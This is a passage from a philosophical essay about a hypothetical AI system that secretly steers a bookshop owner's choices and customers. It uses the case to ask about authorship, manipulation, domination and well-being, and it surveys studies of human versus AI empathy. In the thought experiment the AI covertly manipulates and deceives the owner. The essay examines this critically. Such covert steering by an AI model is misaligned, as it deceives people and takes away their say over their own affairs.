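Someone could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man named Black, who wants Jones to act in a certain way but would rather not intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide the wrong way, perhaps from a twitch in his face, he will use hypnosis or manipulate Jones's brain directly. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thinks he deserves the same blame or praise as he would if Black had not been there, because Black's presence made no difference to what happened. In a footnote, Frankfurt says that a programmed machine could take Black's place.

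Several philosophers replied with a dilemma about the twitch. If the twitch shows that something has already determined what Jones will decide, then people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, he could still have decided otherwise after twitching, so he had an alternative after all.

Derk Pereboom thinks that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame, but he defends Frankfurt on this point with a case about tax, described in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. Joe is tempted to claim an illegal deduction. He would refrain only for moral reasons, and only if he first gave them a certain amount of attention. He can do so whenever he likes, though he might still cheat. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him cheat if he ever becomes that attentive.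 He never does, and he cheats on his own. Nothing determined his decision, since he could have become that attentive at any moment. He did have an alternative of a sort, because becoming attentive would have triggered the device, and he would then not have been to blame for cheating. But Joe didn't know this, so having that alternative can hardly be what makes him blameworthy.

I find this convincing, and it means that a guaranteed result can still be somebody's own doing if the guarantee is never used. If the system never intervened, Ana renewed the lease herself, but she lost control over whether she kept the shop. Frankfurt acknowledges in passing that what Jones does isn't up to him, although in a way it is up to Jones whether he does it on his own. Similarly, the goalkeeper with a defender behind her made the save but couldn't affect the score.

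However, Frankfurt's argument applies only if the guarantee plays no part in the decision, and a real guarantee usually would. If the landlord offered Ana a longer lease because the system had hinted that her rent was safe, the guarantee helped bring about her decision, and the argument no longer applies. The argument also can't be used to excuse the rigged news or the films, because the system did use those.

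### Professor Plum

If an AI did change Ana's desires, she might say that her decision was the system's and not hers. Pereboom's four-case argument threatens that complaint from an unexpected direction, since it is meant to show that manipulation is no worse for responsibility than ordinary causes are. In each case Professor Plum murders a woman named White for personal gain:

1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain by a radio-like device. Just before he thinks about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which inevitably leads him to decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
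2. The neuroscientists don't press any buttons. They programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would make this decision in these circumstances.
3. There are no neuroscientists. Plum's community trained him to be selfish before he was old enough to do anything about it, and his character and circumstances determine his decision.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but he lives in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including this decision.

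Compatibilists think people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. Plum meets their usual conditions for responsibility in all four cases. He acts in character, he wants to have the desire he acts on, the desire isn't irresistible, and he would have decided differently if he had expected worse consequences for himself.

Pereboom argues that Plum is plainly not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. It can't matter whether they intervene a few seconds or forty years before the murder, so he isn't responsible when they program him at birth either. Pereboom also finds no relevant difference between programming and a training that Plum couldn't resist, or between that training and ordinary causes. He thinks the absence of a manipulator in the last case doesn't make Plum responsible, because we would still excuse him if a machine that nobody had designed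 controlled his brain. He concludes that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If determinism is true, the same is true of everyone's decisions, and nobody deserves blame or praise just for what they have done.

If that is right, Ana doesn't deserve credit for opening on Sundays, but she wouldn't have deserved any without the system either.

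Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He starts with an ordinary person in a deterministic universe and says it isn't clear that this person is not responsible. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, it also isn't clear that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom replies that we should start with an open mind about the ordinary case and let the button case influence us. But an open-minded person could just as well let the ordinary case influence her view of the button case, so I think the reply at most makes the two positions equally strong again.

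Philosophers who hold the manipulated Plum responsible have ways to make that view easier to accept. John Martin Fischer suggests that we sense Plum's lack of autonomy and mistake it for a lack of responsibility. McKenna proposes that someone in Sally's position is responsible for what she does but not for the character that led her to do it, whereas Chuck is responsible for both. That seems to describe Ana well. She decided to open on Sundays, but the system had a large part in making her someone who would want to.

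Pereboom and McKenna agree, then, that manipulation makes no special difference to whether Plum deserves blame. Anyone who claims that it does has to find a relevant difference between two of the cases. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when someone directly manipulates Plum, the process leading to his decision runs through another agent in a way that keeps it from being an exercise of Plum's own agency at all. Others say that the button bypasses his capacity to control his own mind.

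Replies like these work best for cases involving buttons. Mele describes a goddess, Diana, who creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into a man named Ernie and that in thirty years Ernie will do what she wants. She never bypasses Ernie's capacities, since she finishes her work before he has any. If he isn't responsible either, bypassing can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that Diana planned what Ernie would do. But Natalie was as sweet as Sally until a freak electrical storm scrambled her values overnight, and it seems wrong to blame her even though nobody planned the storm.

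Even so, I doubt that one verdict has to cover everything from buttons to upbringings. De Marco and Cyr point out that some philosophers hold Plum responsible in some of the cases and not in others. Patrick Todd argues that critics of compatibilism need only show that manipulation *reduces* blame, which is easier to believe than that it removes it. If responsibility comes in degrees, the films the system picked for Ana are closer to an upbringing than to a button. She watched them, found some of them silly and talked about others with her reading group. She used her own judgement all winter, although the system chose the films she was judging.

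### Must manipulation be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. You know what someone is doing when they persuade you by appealing openly to your reasons, or coerce you by leaving you no acceptable choice. A manipulator gets you to decide as he wants without your realizing how he does it, typically by exploiting some weakness in your decision-making. The three were writing about online platforms, which can learn such weaknesses from people's data.

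Michael Klenk thinks manipulation is often hidden but doesn't have to be. His usual counterexample is the guilt trip. A mother tells her son that after everything she has done for him, she supposes she will spend Christmas alone. He knows what she is doing, and he comes home anyway. Klenk instead describes manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants you to do something and picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows you your reasons for doing it.

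Social robots may be another example of manipulation that people can see. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script suited to their cultural background. The paper argues that people may be unable to resist a robot's social cues even when they know how it works. But it also says that such robots are deceptive by design, so they aren't a clean counterexample to the idea that manipulation must be hidden. The mother at Christmas is a better counterexample, though Susser and his colleagues could call what she does pressure instead of manipulation.

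The two definitions give different results for an AI system that secretly uses good reasons to steer people. Suppose it tries to get Ana to think about Sunday trading.

| What the system does | Manipulation as hidden influence | Manipulation as carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sends her the articles that best show the case for and against | Yes, if she can't tell how it is shaping her decision | No |
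| Secretly sends her whichever true articles will get her to open | Yes | Yes |
| Openly keeps reminding her that her staff have children until she gives in | No | Yes |
| Openly sets out the likely costs and takings | No | No |

The top row is the difficult one. Ana can see the articles and judge the arguments herself. The only thing she doesn't know is that the system chose them. If only the arguments persuade her, the system's influence arguably isn't hidden, because she can see those arguments. But if the system also chose the evening when she would be most receptive, the timing influenced her too, and she had no chance to consider it.

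For Klenk, it matters why the system chose those articles. If it would have sent her a misleading story just as readily, had one been more effective, then it was careless about her reasons, and it manipulated her even if everything it sent was true and fair. A system that simply learned what gets shops to open on Sundays would be careless in this sense. This seems to me the more useful definition for AI, since it can identify a bad method even when the method happens to produce a good argument. But the definition is broad. A bookshop that plays slow music so that people linger is also indifferent to their reasons, and calling that manipulation sounds harsh.

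Neither definition covers everything the system did in secret. When it filled the street next door, it gave Ana a real reason to open and left her to notice that reason herself. If doing so was wrong, it was probably not because the system manipulated her.

### The kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that we should worry about what the powerful *could* do to us as well as what they do. One of his examples is the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes, but law and custom allow him to stop her whenever he wants. Pettit says that Nora isn't free, because she does as she likes only with his permission. A slave with a kind master is unfree for the same reason. On this view, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices and she can't control how he uses it.

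Pettit supports this with an argument about flattery. If freedom required only that nobody interfere with you, a slave could free himself by charming his master into leaving him alone. That is absurd, since he would still depend on his master's goodwill. So freedom must require that nobody has that kind of power over you.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, applies a similar idea to an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their interests. He compares it to a legal guardian for the whole human race and argues that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. His main evidence is Frederick Douglass's remark that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy, which he uses to answer slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happy. The remark is a good reason to disbelieve the slaveholders, but it can't show what is wrong with a kind master whose slaves truly are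 happy, which is the case Pettit needs.

Ana's system would be an unusual master because she doesn't know it exists. Nora has to wheedle and hide things, and a slave has to watch his master's moods. Ana does none of this, so she escapes much of what makes living under someone else's power degrading. The argument about flattery is also weaker here, since she has never had to please the system to be left alone. But Nora can walk out, as she does at the end of the play, while Ana can't leave the system, argue with it or complain about it because she doesn't know it's there.

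A power that nobody uses seems to take nothing away from a good result. If the system could have ruined Ana but never considered it, her Sunday takings are just as good and her decision to open was just as much hers. Frankfurt's reasoning about Black applies here too, since removing the unused power would change nothing that happened. Matthew Kramer makes a related point about freedom. He describes a gentle giant who could easily rule the nearby village but hates the idea and lives alone in the hills, and he denies that the villagers are any less free because of the giant. The point about results doesn't depend on whether Kramer is right about freedom.

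But a power can go unused because its holder wouldn't use it or because its holder didn't need to. The giant wouldn't stop a villager from moving away, so the villagers can leave. Black never intervened, but he would have stopped Jones, so Jones had no choice. If the system would have allowed Ana to give up the lease, it was like the giant, and only someone who agrees with Pettit will think its power made her less free. If it would have prevented her, she could never have closed the shop, and Kramer can agree that she was less free.

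Pettit can accept all of this without claiming that the bookshop is worth any less, because his complaint is about Ana's standing. Enoch's paper draws a similar distinction between two senses of autonomy. A person has autonomy as non-alienation when her life fits her own values, and autonomy as sovereignty when she has the final say over her own affairs. If Ana would have agreed to everything the system did, her three years may fit her values very well. But the system never asked her, so she didn't have the final say.

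## Is it the deception that does the damage?

The system never asked Ana because it never told her that it existed. If the secrecy explains everything she has lost, she would have lost nothing had she known about the same help. But a secret usually hides something that may be bad in its own right, such as contempt or control, and philosophers' favourite example of a lifelong deception hides many such things.

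### The deceived businessman

Two businessmen die content, each believing that he had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of his community. The first man was right, but the second man's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were only using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business will soon be bankrupt. He never suspected any of this, so the two lives felt the same to the men who lived them. Was one life better than the other?

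Shelly Kagan discusses the deceived businessman in *Me and My Life* (1994), and Weijers's *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (2017) compares the two lives. The businessman is a better comparison for Ana's case than the experience machine because he lives among real people and makes real decisions. Like Ana, he is wrong only about some facts that matter a great deal to him.

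Hedonists have to say that the two lives were equally good for the men who lived them. On the Success Theory, which counts desires about one's own life, the deceived man did much worse, since he wanted his wife to love him, not just to believe that she did. Objective-list theorists can reach the same verdict without asking what he wanted, because Parfit's sample list of bad things includes betrayal as well as deception.

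Weijers asks desire theorists why we don't want people to deceive us. If the desire is arbitrary, fulfilling it may do us no good, and if it rests on something valuable, they should say what that is. Parfit describes a similar problem, using John Rawls's example of a man who could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. The Success Theory implies that counting grass could be better for him, which is hard to believe. So a desire theorist needs some reason to think that the businessman's wish for the truth matters more than a wish to count grass.

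The example also combines two losses, being deceived and not being loved. Suppose the businessman's wife had told him on their tenth anniversary that she no longer loved him. He would have known the truth but still lacked her love. Kirton argues that when we trust people, our basic concern is whether we matter to them for our own sake, and that a betrayal can show us that we don't. If so, much of what the businessman lacked was other people's regard, which their honesty wouldn't have given him.

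The deception also deprived him of the chance to decide whether to leave his wife, dismiss his partner or find better friends, because he thought all was well. Even a hedonist can regret that, if those changes would have made the man happier.

### Nagel on betrayal

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, disputes the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. The saying implies that it is no misfortune for a man if his friends betray him and mock him behind his back, as long as he never suffers for it. It also implies that a writer isn't harmed if, after his death, people come to believe that his brother wrote all his books.

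A hedonist can explain why we dread betrayal by pointing to the pain of finding out. In a fuller version of his argument, quoted in Fischer's *Our Stories* (2009), Nagel says that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and not that betrayal is bad because discovering it makes us unhappy. His view has the advantage of explaining why the unhappiness is *reasonable*. If a betrayal did harm only through its discovery, a businessman who learned of one by opening the wrong letter would have nothing to be unhappy about except his own unhappiness, and a pill that made him forget the letter would undo the harm.

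Weijers suggests another source for our reactions. We have experience only of betrayals that came to light, and these usually ended badly, so our gut feelings may be a poor guide to betrayals that stay secret. This could explain why an undiscovered affair strikes us as bad for the husband, but not why his grief on discovering it would be reasonable, so it answers only part of Nagel's argument.

A more serious difficulty is that something can be bad, and reasonably upsetting, without being bad *for you*. News of an earthquake on another continent makes people unhappy because the earthquake is bad, not the other way round, but the earthquake hasn't lowered their own well-being. Similarly, in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) says she would refuse to enter the machine because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, and she is fairly sure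 she would want this whether or not it was good for her. So Nagel may be right about the order of explanation without settling whether the businessman himself was worse off.

### The experience requirement

Hedonists can defend the old saying with what James Griffin named the experience requirement, the general principle that nothing can affect your well-being unless it affects your experience. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), considers this the right motivation for hedonism. Richard Kraut accepts something similar. As Theunissen explains, Kraut denies that the quality of your life depends at all on whether your friends actually care for you, or whether anyone reads the work you gave your best years to.

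Bramble defends the requirement by arguing that if something could be bad for you without your ever experiencing it, then events after your death could make your life worse for you, which he finds unbelievable. Parfit says a Success Theorist should accept that consequence. If the exiled parent in his example is worse off because of the children's failures, which nobody can report, it can hardly matter whether the children fail before or after the parent dies, since death only ensures that the parent will never know. Nagel likewise thinks that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man. Both sides agree that undiscovered and posthumous harms are either both possible or both impossible, but they disagree about which is easier to believe.

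Another argument for the requirement is that it explains why only beings with experiences can be well or badly off, and why nothing is good or bad for a stone. A desire theorist can explain this too, if only beings with experiences have desires of the relevant kind. It doesn't follow that these beings must experience the fulfilment of each desire to benefit from it.

Hawkins describes a weaker principle, on which facts about the world can be good or bad for you only if you know about them. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (Forrester 2023) discusses a requirement of this kind for desire theories. Under the weaker principle, the affair isn't bad for the businessman, because he doesn't know about it. But the other man's wife really loves him, and he knows it, so he has a good that the deceived man lacks. The deceived life is therefore worse under this principle, even though the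 deception does no positive harm.

### Informed happiness

L. W. Sumner's theory lies between hedonism and its rivals. Hawkins explains that, for Sumner, well-being is *authentic* happiness. You have to feel good and judge that your life is going well, but this counts in full only if your happiness doesn't depend on false information and the values behind it are your own. On this view, the businessman was worse off than he thought, even though he was happy.

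On Sumner's theory, you can be worse off than you think but never better off, because well-being requires happiness and you know whether you are happy. Suppose Ana saved her shop without any help, but somebody falsely tells her that an AI system saved it. For Sumner, the fact that she saved it can't make her better off while she doesn't believe it, whereas on the Success Theory it can, if she wanted to save the shop herself.

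In the main case, Sumner's view would discount only some of Ana's happiness. It would discount her pride in having turned the place around, because that depends on who sent the customers, but not her pleasure in a busy Saturday. The discount also depends a good deal on Ana's temperament, because a hidden fact matters only if knowing it would undermine her happiness. If she would laugh at the truth and go back to unpacking books, she has lost little or nothing.

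### The man and his life

Kagan suggests a different compromise. He thinks that how well off a person is and how well that person's life is going may be judged by different standards, though we tend to assume that the two always match. The deceived man's *life* went worse, because his marriage and career were parts of it and were not what they seemed, but the *man* may have been no worse off.

Kagan's reasoning in *The Limits of Well-Being* (1992) is that a benefit to a person must make some difference to that person's own internal properties. An affair in another town changes nothing in the husband's mind or body. Kagan finds the premise overwhelmingly plausible but admits that he has no argument for it. Nagel would reject it. He thinks that the subject of good and bad fortune is a person "identified by his history and his possibilities", not just by his current condition. His example is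 an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him as contented as a well-fed baby. The patient doesn't mind his condition, but we pity the man who has lost so much. Kagan could reply that the injury at least changed the man himself, while the affair changed nothing in the husband.

The distinction is useful for Ana even if Kagan's premise is wrong. She can say that her life contains one fewer success than she thought without claiming that anything bad happened to her. It is less clear whether she should care about the success of her life or about her own well-being, and a friend who wished her well would presumably want both for her.

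Kagan later explored a view on which the businessman himself is worse off. In *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009), being well off means taking pleasure in good things that you really have. The deceived man took plenty of pleasure in what he believed was his wife's love, but she did not love him.

### When does the loss happen?

If Ana is worse off, there should be a time when she became worse off. On hedonism, that was the afternoon she found out, and on the Success Theory, it was the day the system began to steer. If her ignorance was the bad thing, the loss began with her first false belief and ended when she found out, so that afternoon was good in one respect even though it was miserable in most others.

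Some losses may not happen at any particular time. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* distinguishes how well someone is doing at a moment from how well a longer period goes for them. The businessman may have been doing well at every dinner with his wife, even though the marriage was not a good one. Nagel goes further. He thinks some misfortunes may have no exact time or place, even though we can say exactly when and where the person who suffered them lived.

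The timing affects what we should think of the person who tells Ana. If finding out lowers the value of her three years, that person damages them. If it only reveals what they were worth, that person hurts her feelings but doesn't change the value of those years.

Suppose that Georgia, the runner who wanted to beat last year's time, finishes two minutes faster and celebrates. In the spring the organizers measure the course again and find that it was half a kilometre short. Georgia didn't lose her record when they measured it, because she had never set one. Nobody had deceived her. Ana's belief that she had rescued the shop alone was likewise false before she learned the truth.

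Discovery could still affect those years through what Ana does next. If she closes the shop in disgust, all those Sundays will have led to nothing. But the same would be true if the shop burned down, so the damage would come from the closure, not the knowledge.

Ana's feelings when she looks back are not a reliable measure of what the three years were worth. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would regret neither choice. If a lack of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. Similarly, Ana will look back on the years with pride if nobody tells her, and may look back on them as a sham if somebody does. Both judgements are about the same years, so at least one is wrong. Calling them a sham probably goes too far, because she did enjoy the reading group and nothing she learns later can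 change that.

### Harmless secrets

It would be odd to say that anyone's life is worse for the secrets kept in these three cases. Your friends lie for a month about their plans for Saturday because they are throwing you a surprise party. A student receives a bursary from an anonymous donor. A couple ask their midwife not to tell them their baby's sex.

Good intentions aren't enough to explain this. Suppose the guests behind the sofa are actors, because your sister didn't want you to know how few people would come. Or suppose the donor tells the student that she has won an essay competition, to spare her pride. Your sister and the donor both mean well, and the student gets the same money. But you don't have the friends you thought you had, and the student hasn't won a competition.

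If the harmless secrets came out, people would still have what they value. The party is still a party with your friends once you know how they arranged it, and the bursary is still a gift. The people who don't know the secret would also accept the secrecy if someone explained it to them, and the couple asked for it. In two of the three cases, they know that something is being kept from them, so they won't base plans on a mistake.

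Weijers invented a harder case. Jenny and Fred are happily married atheists whose favourite pastime is sharing arguments against religion. Fred secretly converts. He watches services online when she is out, deletes his browsing history and keeps up the conversations because she loves them. His new faith makes him a more devoted husband, which makes her happier, and they both die in a balloon accident before she finds out. Weijers asks whether her life was better than that of a second Jenny, whose husband took up an online game instead and never deceived her. The second Jenny has a more ordinary marriage and is less happy.

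He designed the case to remove several faults in the story of the businessman. The deception is small enough to be believable, Fred is kind, and you have to give up some happiness to avoid the lie. The last change avoids the freebie problem, since in the original you can have an honest life without giving up any happiness.

Many readers will probably prefer the first Jenny's life, though Weijers doesn't report any survey. That preference wouldn't show that the deception did her no harm, because she also gets a more loving husband, which anyone who values real relationships will count in her favour. Her marriage would survive the truth, but some of her pleasure in those conversations came from believing that her husband agreed with her, and for most of their marriage he didn't. A fairer test would give the second Jenny an equally devoted husband and equal happiness, although that would bring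 back the freebie problem.

Richards, in *Lying to Make Friends*, goes further than Weijers and argues that in a surprising number of cases we are required, not just allowed, to deceive people into believing we are their friends. Even if that is right, it is a claim about what we should do, not about whether the deceived person has a friend. A lonely man whose visitor only pretends to like him may be much better off for the visits but still not have a friend.

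### The same help in the open

Ana's secret looks more like the essay competition than the bursary, because it concerns something she thinks she did. We can separate the deception from the loss of authorship by independently varying whether she rescued the shop herself and whether she believes she did. Hawkins uses four lives of this kind to distinguish theories on which facts have value from theories on which knowledge does. In Ana's version, we assume she wanted to rescue the shop herself.

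| Did Ana rescue the shop herself? | What she believes | If only fulfilling her desire counts | If only knowing the truth counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | That she did | Better | Better |
| Yes | That the system did | Better | Worse |
| No | That she did | Worse | Worse |
| No | That the system helped | Worse | Better |

Finding out moves Ana from the third row to the fourth. If only her desire counts, finding out changes nothing, and if only knowledge counts, it undoes all the damage. Hawkins points out that a theory can give weight to both, and the second row suggests that it should. If Ana wrongly thinks that an AI system saved her, she has something to be glad about without knowing it, and learning the truth would also be good for her.

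Disclosure therefore repairs some of Ana's losses, and how many depends on when it comes.

| What Ana lacks while the help is secret | If she knows from the start | If she finds out after three years |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs about why customers come | She has them | She has them, but late |
| A chance to refuse the help | She has it, if the system would respect a refusal | She has it only for the future |
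| An understanding of what her own work achieves | She can have it while she works | She can correct her picture of the past |
| A rescue she carried out alone | She still lacks it | She still lacks it |
| Control over whether the shop survives | It depends on what the system would do | It depends on what the system would do |

The condition in the second row is necessary. A system could tell Ana on the first morning that it was there and that it would save the shop whatever she said. It would be honest, but she would have no more say than before.

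The system could also act in secret without any real loss of authorship on her part. If it had secretly sent her one customer in three years, who bought a birthday card, it would have deceived her about almost nothing she cared about, and the rescue would be as much her own work as any shopkeeper's is.

So the secrecy explains why Ana relied on a false picture and why she never got to say no, but not why the rescue wasn't hers alone. It still wouldn't have been hers alone if an adviser had openly worked beside her in the shop every day, choosing the stock and bringing in the customers.

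## Does it matter that the maker was an AI and not a person?

Ana's rescue would have been no more her own work with a human helper. A rich aunt who secretly steered the shop using the same methods would have left her just as misinformed and with just as little say. Yet many people would mind the AI system more than the aunt. Either a person adds something that an AI system can't, or these people are prejudiced against machines.

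### What a person might add

Suppose that on the night Ana was about to give up the lease, she got an unsigned message through the shop's website. It said that closing a shop doesn't make anyone a failure and that she should sleep before deciding. She slept, and in the morning she kept the lease. Either the aunt or the system could have written that message in exactly the same words.

If the aunt wrote it, the message expressed concern that she actually felt. She also gave up an evening she could have spent on her own affairs. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes the psychologist Anat Perry's argument that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that she matters. If the aunt had once closed a business herself, Ana was also hearing from someone who knew what such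 a night is like.

None of these reasons applies only to AI. A call-centre worker who pastes comforting paragraphs from a template all day may not give Ana any of these things either, and an AI system that cared about her would give her at least the first. Wenger and colleagues state that AI has no emotional experience, and so no genuine wish to relieve anyone's suffering. If they are wrong about some system, the objection to its messages is much weaker.

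The reasons also don't apply to most of what the system did for Ana. A fair loan isn't an act of sympathy, and its terms wouldn't be any better if whoever arranged the timing had been fond of her.

Inzlicht, Cameron and two colleagues have argued elsewhere that empathy should be judged by its effect on the recipient. An AI system is available at midnight and doesn't get tired of other people's troubles. Those are good reasons to let people use one, but they don't show that Ana has everything she would have had if her aunt had written.

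### Could a reader supply the missing author?

Works of art can also communicate someone's experience, which raises the question of whether an AI system can be an artist at all. The philosopher Claire Anscomb argues that AI systems cannot be artistically creative. A simple argument for that conclusion is that creativity takes more than novelty. Frost makes patterns on a window that nobody has seen before, but it isn't creative, because it isn't trying to do anything and can't tell a good pattern from a dull one. An artist chooses things for reasons, notices when something isn't working and changes it. If an AI system has no aims or standards of its own, its pictures are more like frost patterns than like an artist's work.

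The weak point in the argument is the phrase "of its own". A system that discards nine drafts and keeps the tenth is applying some standard, and many human artists got their standards from a teacher. If the argument does work, it limits what we can admire anyone for having done, as with Dutton's driftwood, but it doesn't make the pictures any less beautiful.

A work made with AI may still have a human artist. In *AI-aesthetics and the artificial author*, Arielli reports that the artist Mario Klingemann compares AI to a piano, which nobody credits with the sonata played on it. Arielli replies that this piano can play itself and compose. How well the comparison holds probably depends on how the person uses the AI. Someone who rejects two hundred images before finding the one she had in mind has a better claim to authorship than someone who typed one line and kept the first result.

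Arielli also suggests that readers and viewers may construct an author from the work itself, whoever or whatever made it. Critics call this figure the implied author. Someone reading a comic novel, for example, may form an impression of a dry, rather forgiving person telling the story. Because that impression comes from the sentences, the reader could keep it even after learning that a machine wrote them.

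We don't always need even an implied author. Arielli points out that nobody asks what a phone's designer was trying to tell them, and that a formulaic detective story can satisfy us without our thinking about the writer's feelings. In front of a Jackson Pollock, though, Arielli says we also want to know what the painter felt. In 1966 the engineer Michael Noll showed people a Mondrian and a computer-generated picture in the same style, and some of them preferred the computer's. Noll warned that his participants had little artistic training and that artists might have answered differently.

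An implied author is enough for interpreting a novel, but not for gratitude. We can infer from the midnight message Ana received that its implied author is kind, but an implied author was never kind *to Ana*. An implied author also hasn't lived through anything, so a famine memoir whose survivor is only implied is fiction, however well it reads.

### The same reply under two labels

Experimenters can keep the words the same and change only what people believe about the writer, as in the example of the aunt. Any resulting change in the ratings is a label effect.

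Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies of this kind with 6,282 people. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes the first. Each participant described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers had told some participants that they were paired with an AI and others that they were paired with another participant.

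People who thought a human had replied rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic and felt 0.43 standard deviations more mutual warmth and trust. The difference in empathy is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought a human had replied would have given the higher empathy rating about six times out of ten. Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the study with a different AI model and usable data from 272 participants, and found differences of 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for warmth and trust.

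Across their studies, Rubin and colleagues found the effect with short and long replies, different delays and several AI models. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person.

They also found that some people in the human group suspected, without any prompting, that the writer had used AI. Those with stronger suspicions found the replies less empathic. The trend in Zhao's smaller sample was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. The pattern would be hard to interpret in any case, because the researchers didn't assign the suspicions. A reply that missed the point might have made people suspect AI, rather than the suspicion making the reply seem less empathic.

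When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, note that Rubin's participants would wait significantly longer for a person's reply even when they could have had an AI's immediately. Waiting means giving up time, so this is better evidence than a rating would be that people want a human reply for more than its wording.

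### Choosing the human and preferring the AI's reply

Wenger and colleagues let people choose between replies from a human and replies from an AI, and labeled both truthfully. In the first of four studies, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI" and read the reply. Participants chose the human deck 57% of the time in this study and 58% to 62% of the time in the other three, but they rated the AI's replies higher in all four.

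These results are compatible with Rubin's because the two teams changed different things. Rubin and colleagues changed only the label, while Wenger and colleagues changed both the label and the replies, and the AI's replies were good enough to outweigh the label's effect. An earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied the reply and the label separately. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but an AI label made them feel less heard, whoever had written the reply. When the labels were correct, people felt about equally heard by the AI and by humans.

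The AI's advantage also depends on who writes the human replies. In Wenger's first study, where undergraduates wrote them, the AI led by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, where the human replies came from people picked for their empathy and from trained crisis responders, it led by about 0.2. The fourth study used participants' own troubles instead of imagined ones, and the AI led by 0.26. Against the best human replies, the AI had no reliable advantage in how authentic the reply felt or how connected people felt to the responder.

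People who chose the human and then rated the AI higher weren't necessarily making a mistake. You can think a hotel's welcome letter is better written than a letter from your brother and still prefer to hear from your brother. But the humans in these studies were students, volunteers and paid strangers, so a relationship can hardly explain why participants turned down the AI. The preference for the human also wasn't very strong. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

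Onlookers seem to mind the AI label less. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked people to compare replies to somebody else's experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, even when they knew which replies came from the AI. An onlooker can treat a sympathetic message as a piece of writing because she isn't the one who needs somebody to care.

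### Advice about reflux and break-ups

People want advice to be right as well as kind, so their reactions to it may show whether they doubt an AI's competence or its concern. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two early experiments with 2,280 participants. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 draft answers to patients' questions about matters such as acid reflux and giving up smoking, and a doctor edited them. They then presented the same answers as the work of a doctor, an AI or the two together.

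People found the answers less empathic and less reliable if they thought AI was involved, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and were less willing to follow them. But they found them just as easy to understand, which Reis and colleagues take as a sign that participants weren't simply marking the AI down on everything. Surprisingly, people rated answers attributed to a doctor and AI together no more reliable than those attributed to AI alone, although a doctor might have been expected to catch mistakes. About 19% of people saved a link to the service that supposedly gave the answers, whether they thought it offered a doctor or a chatbot.

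Festor and colleagues found less evidence of a label effect. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, and told readers that a person or an AI had written them. Readers thought GPT-4's advice was better whatever the label. In the first experiment, with 641 people, no label effect met the researchers' threshold for significance. In the second, they repeated the label on every page. People then rated advice labelled as AI-written about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale for overall quality and for emotional empathy, but the differences in two other kinds of empathy again did not meet the threshold.

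This finding is a useful correction to the idea that people always penalize AI, but it is weaker than it looks. The first experiment's averages were all slightly lower under the AI label, and the researchers used a stricter standard than usual. Nearly a third of the original participants couldn't correctly recall the instructions that included the label, so many presumably hadn't paid it much attention. The researchers excluded these people, but the rest may not have thought much about the label either.

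### Finding out afterwards

Ana had already formed her opinion of the three years when she learned about the system. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) studied readers in a similar position in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. They had 261 people in Japan read texts such as an encyclopedia entry, a passage from a novel and a letter to a friend in hospital, and rate the author. Then they told the readers that an AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again. In fact, an AI had written all of the texts, apart from minor corrections.

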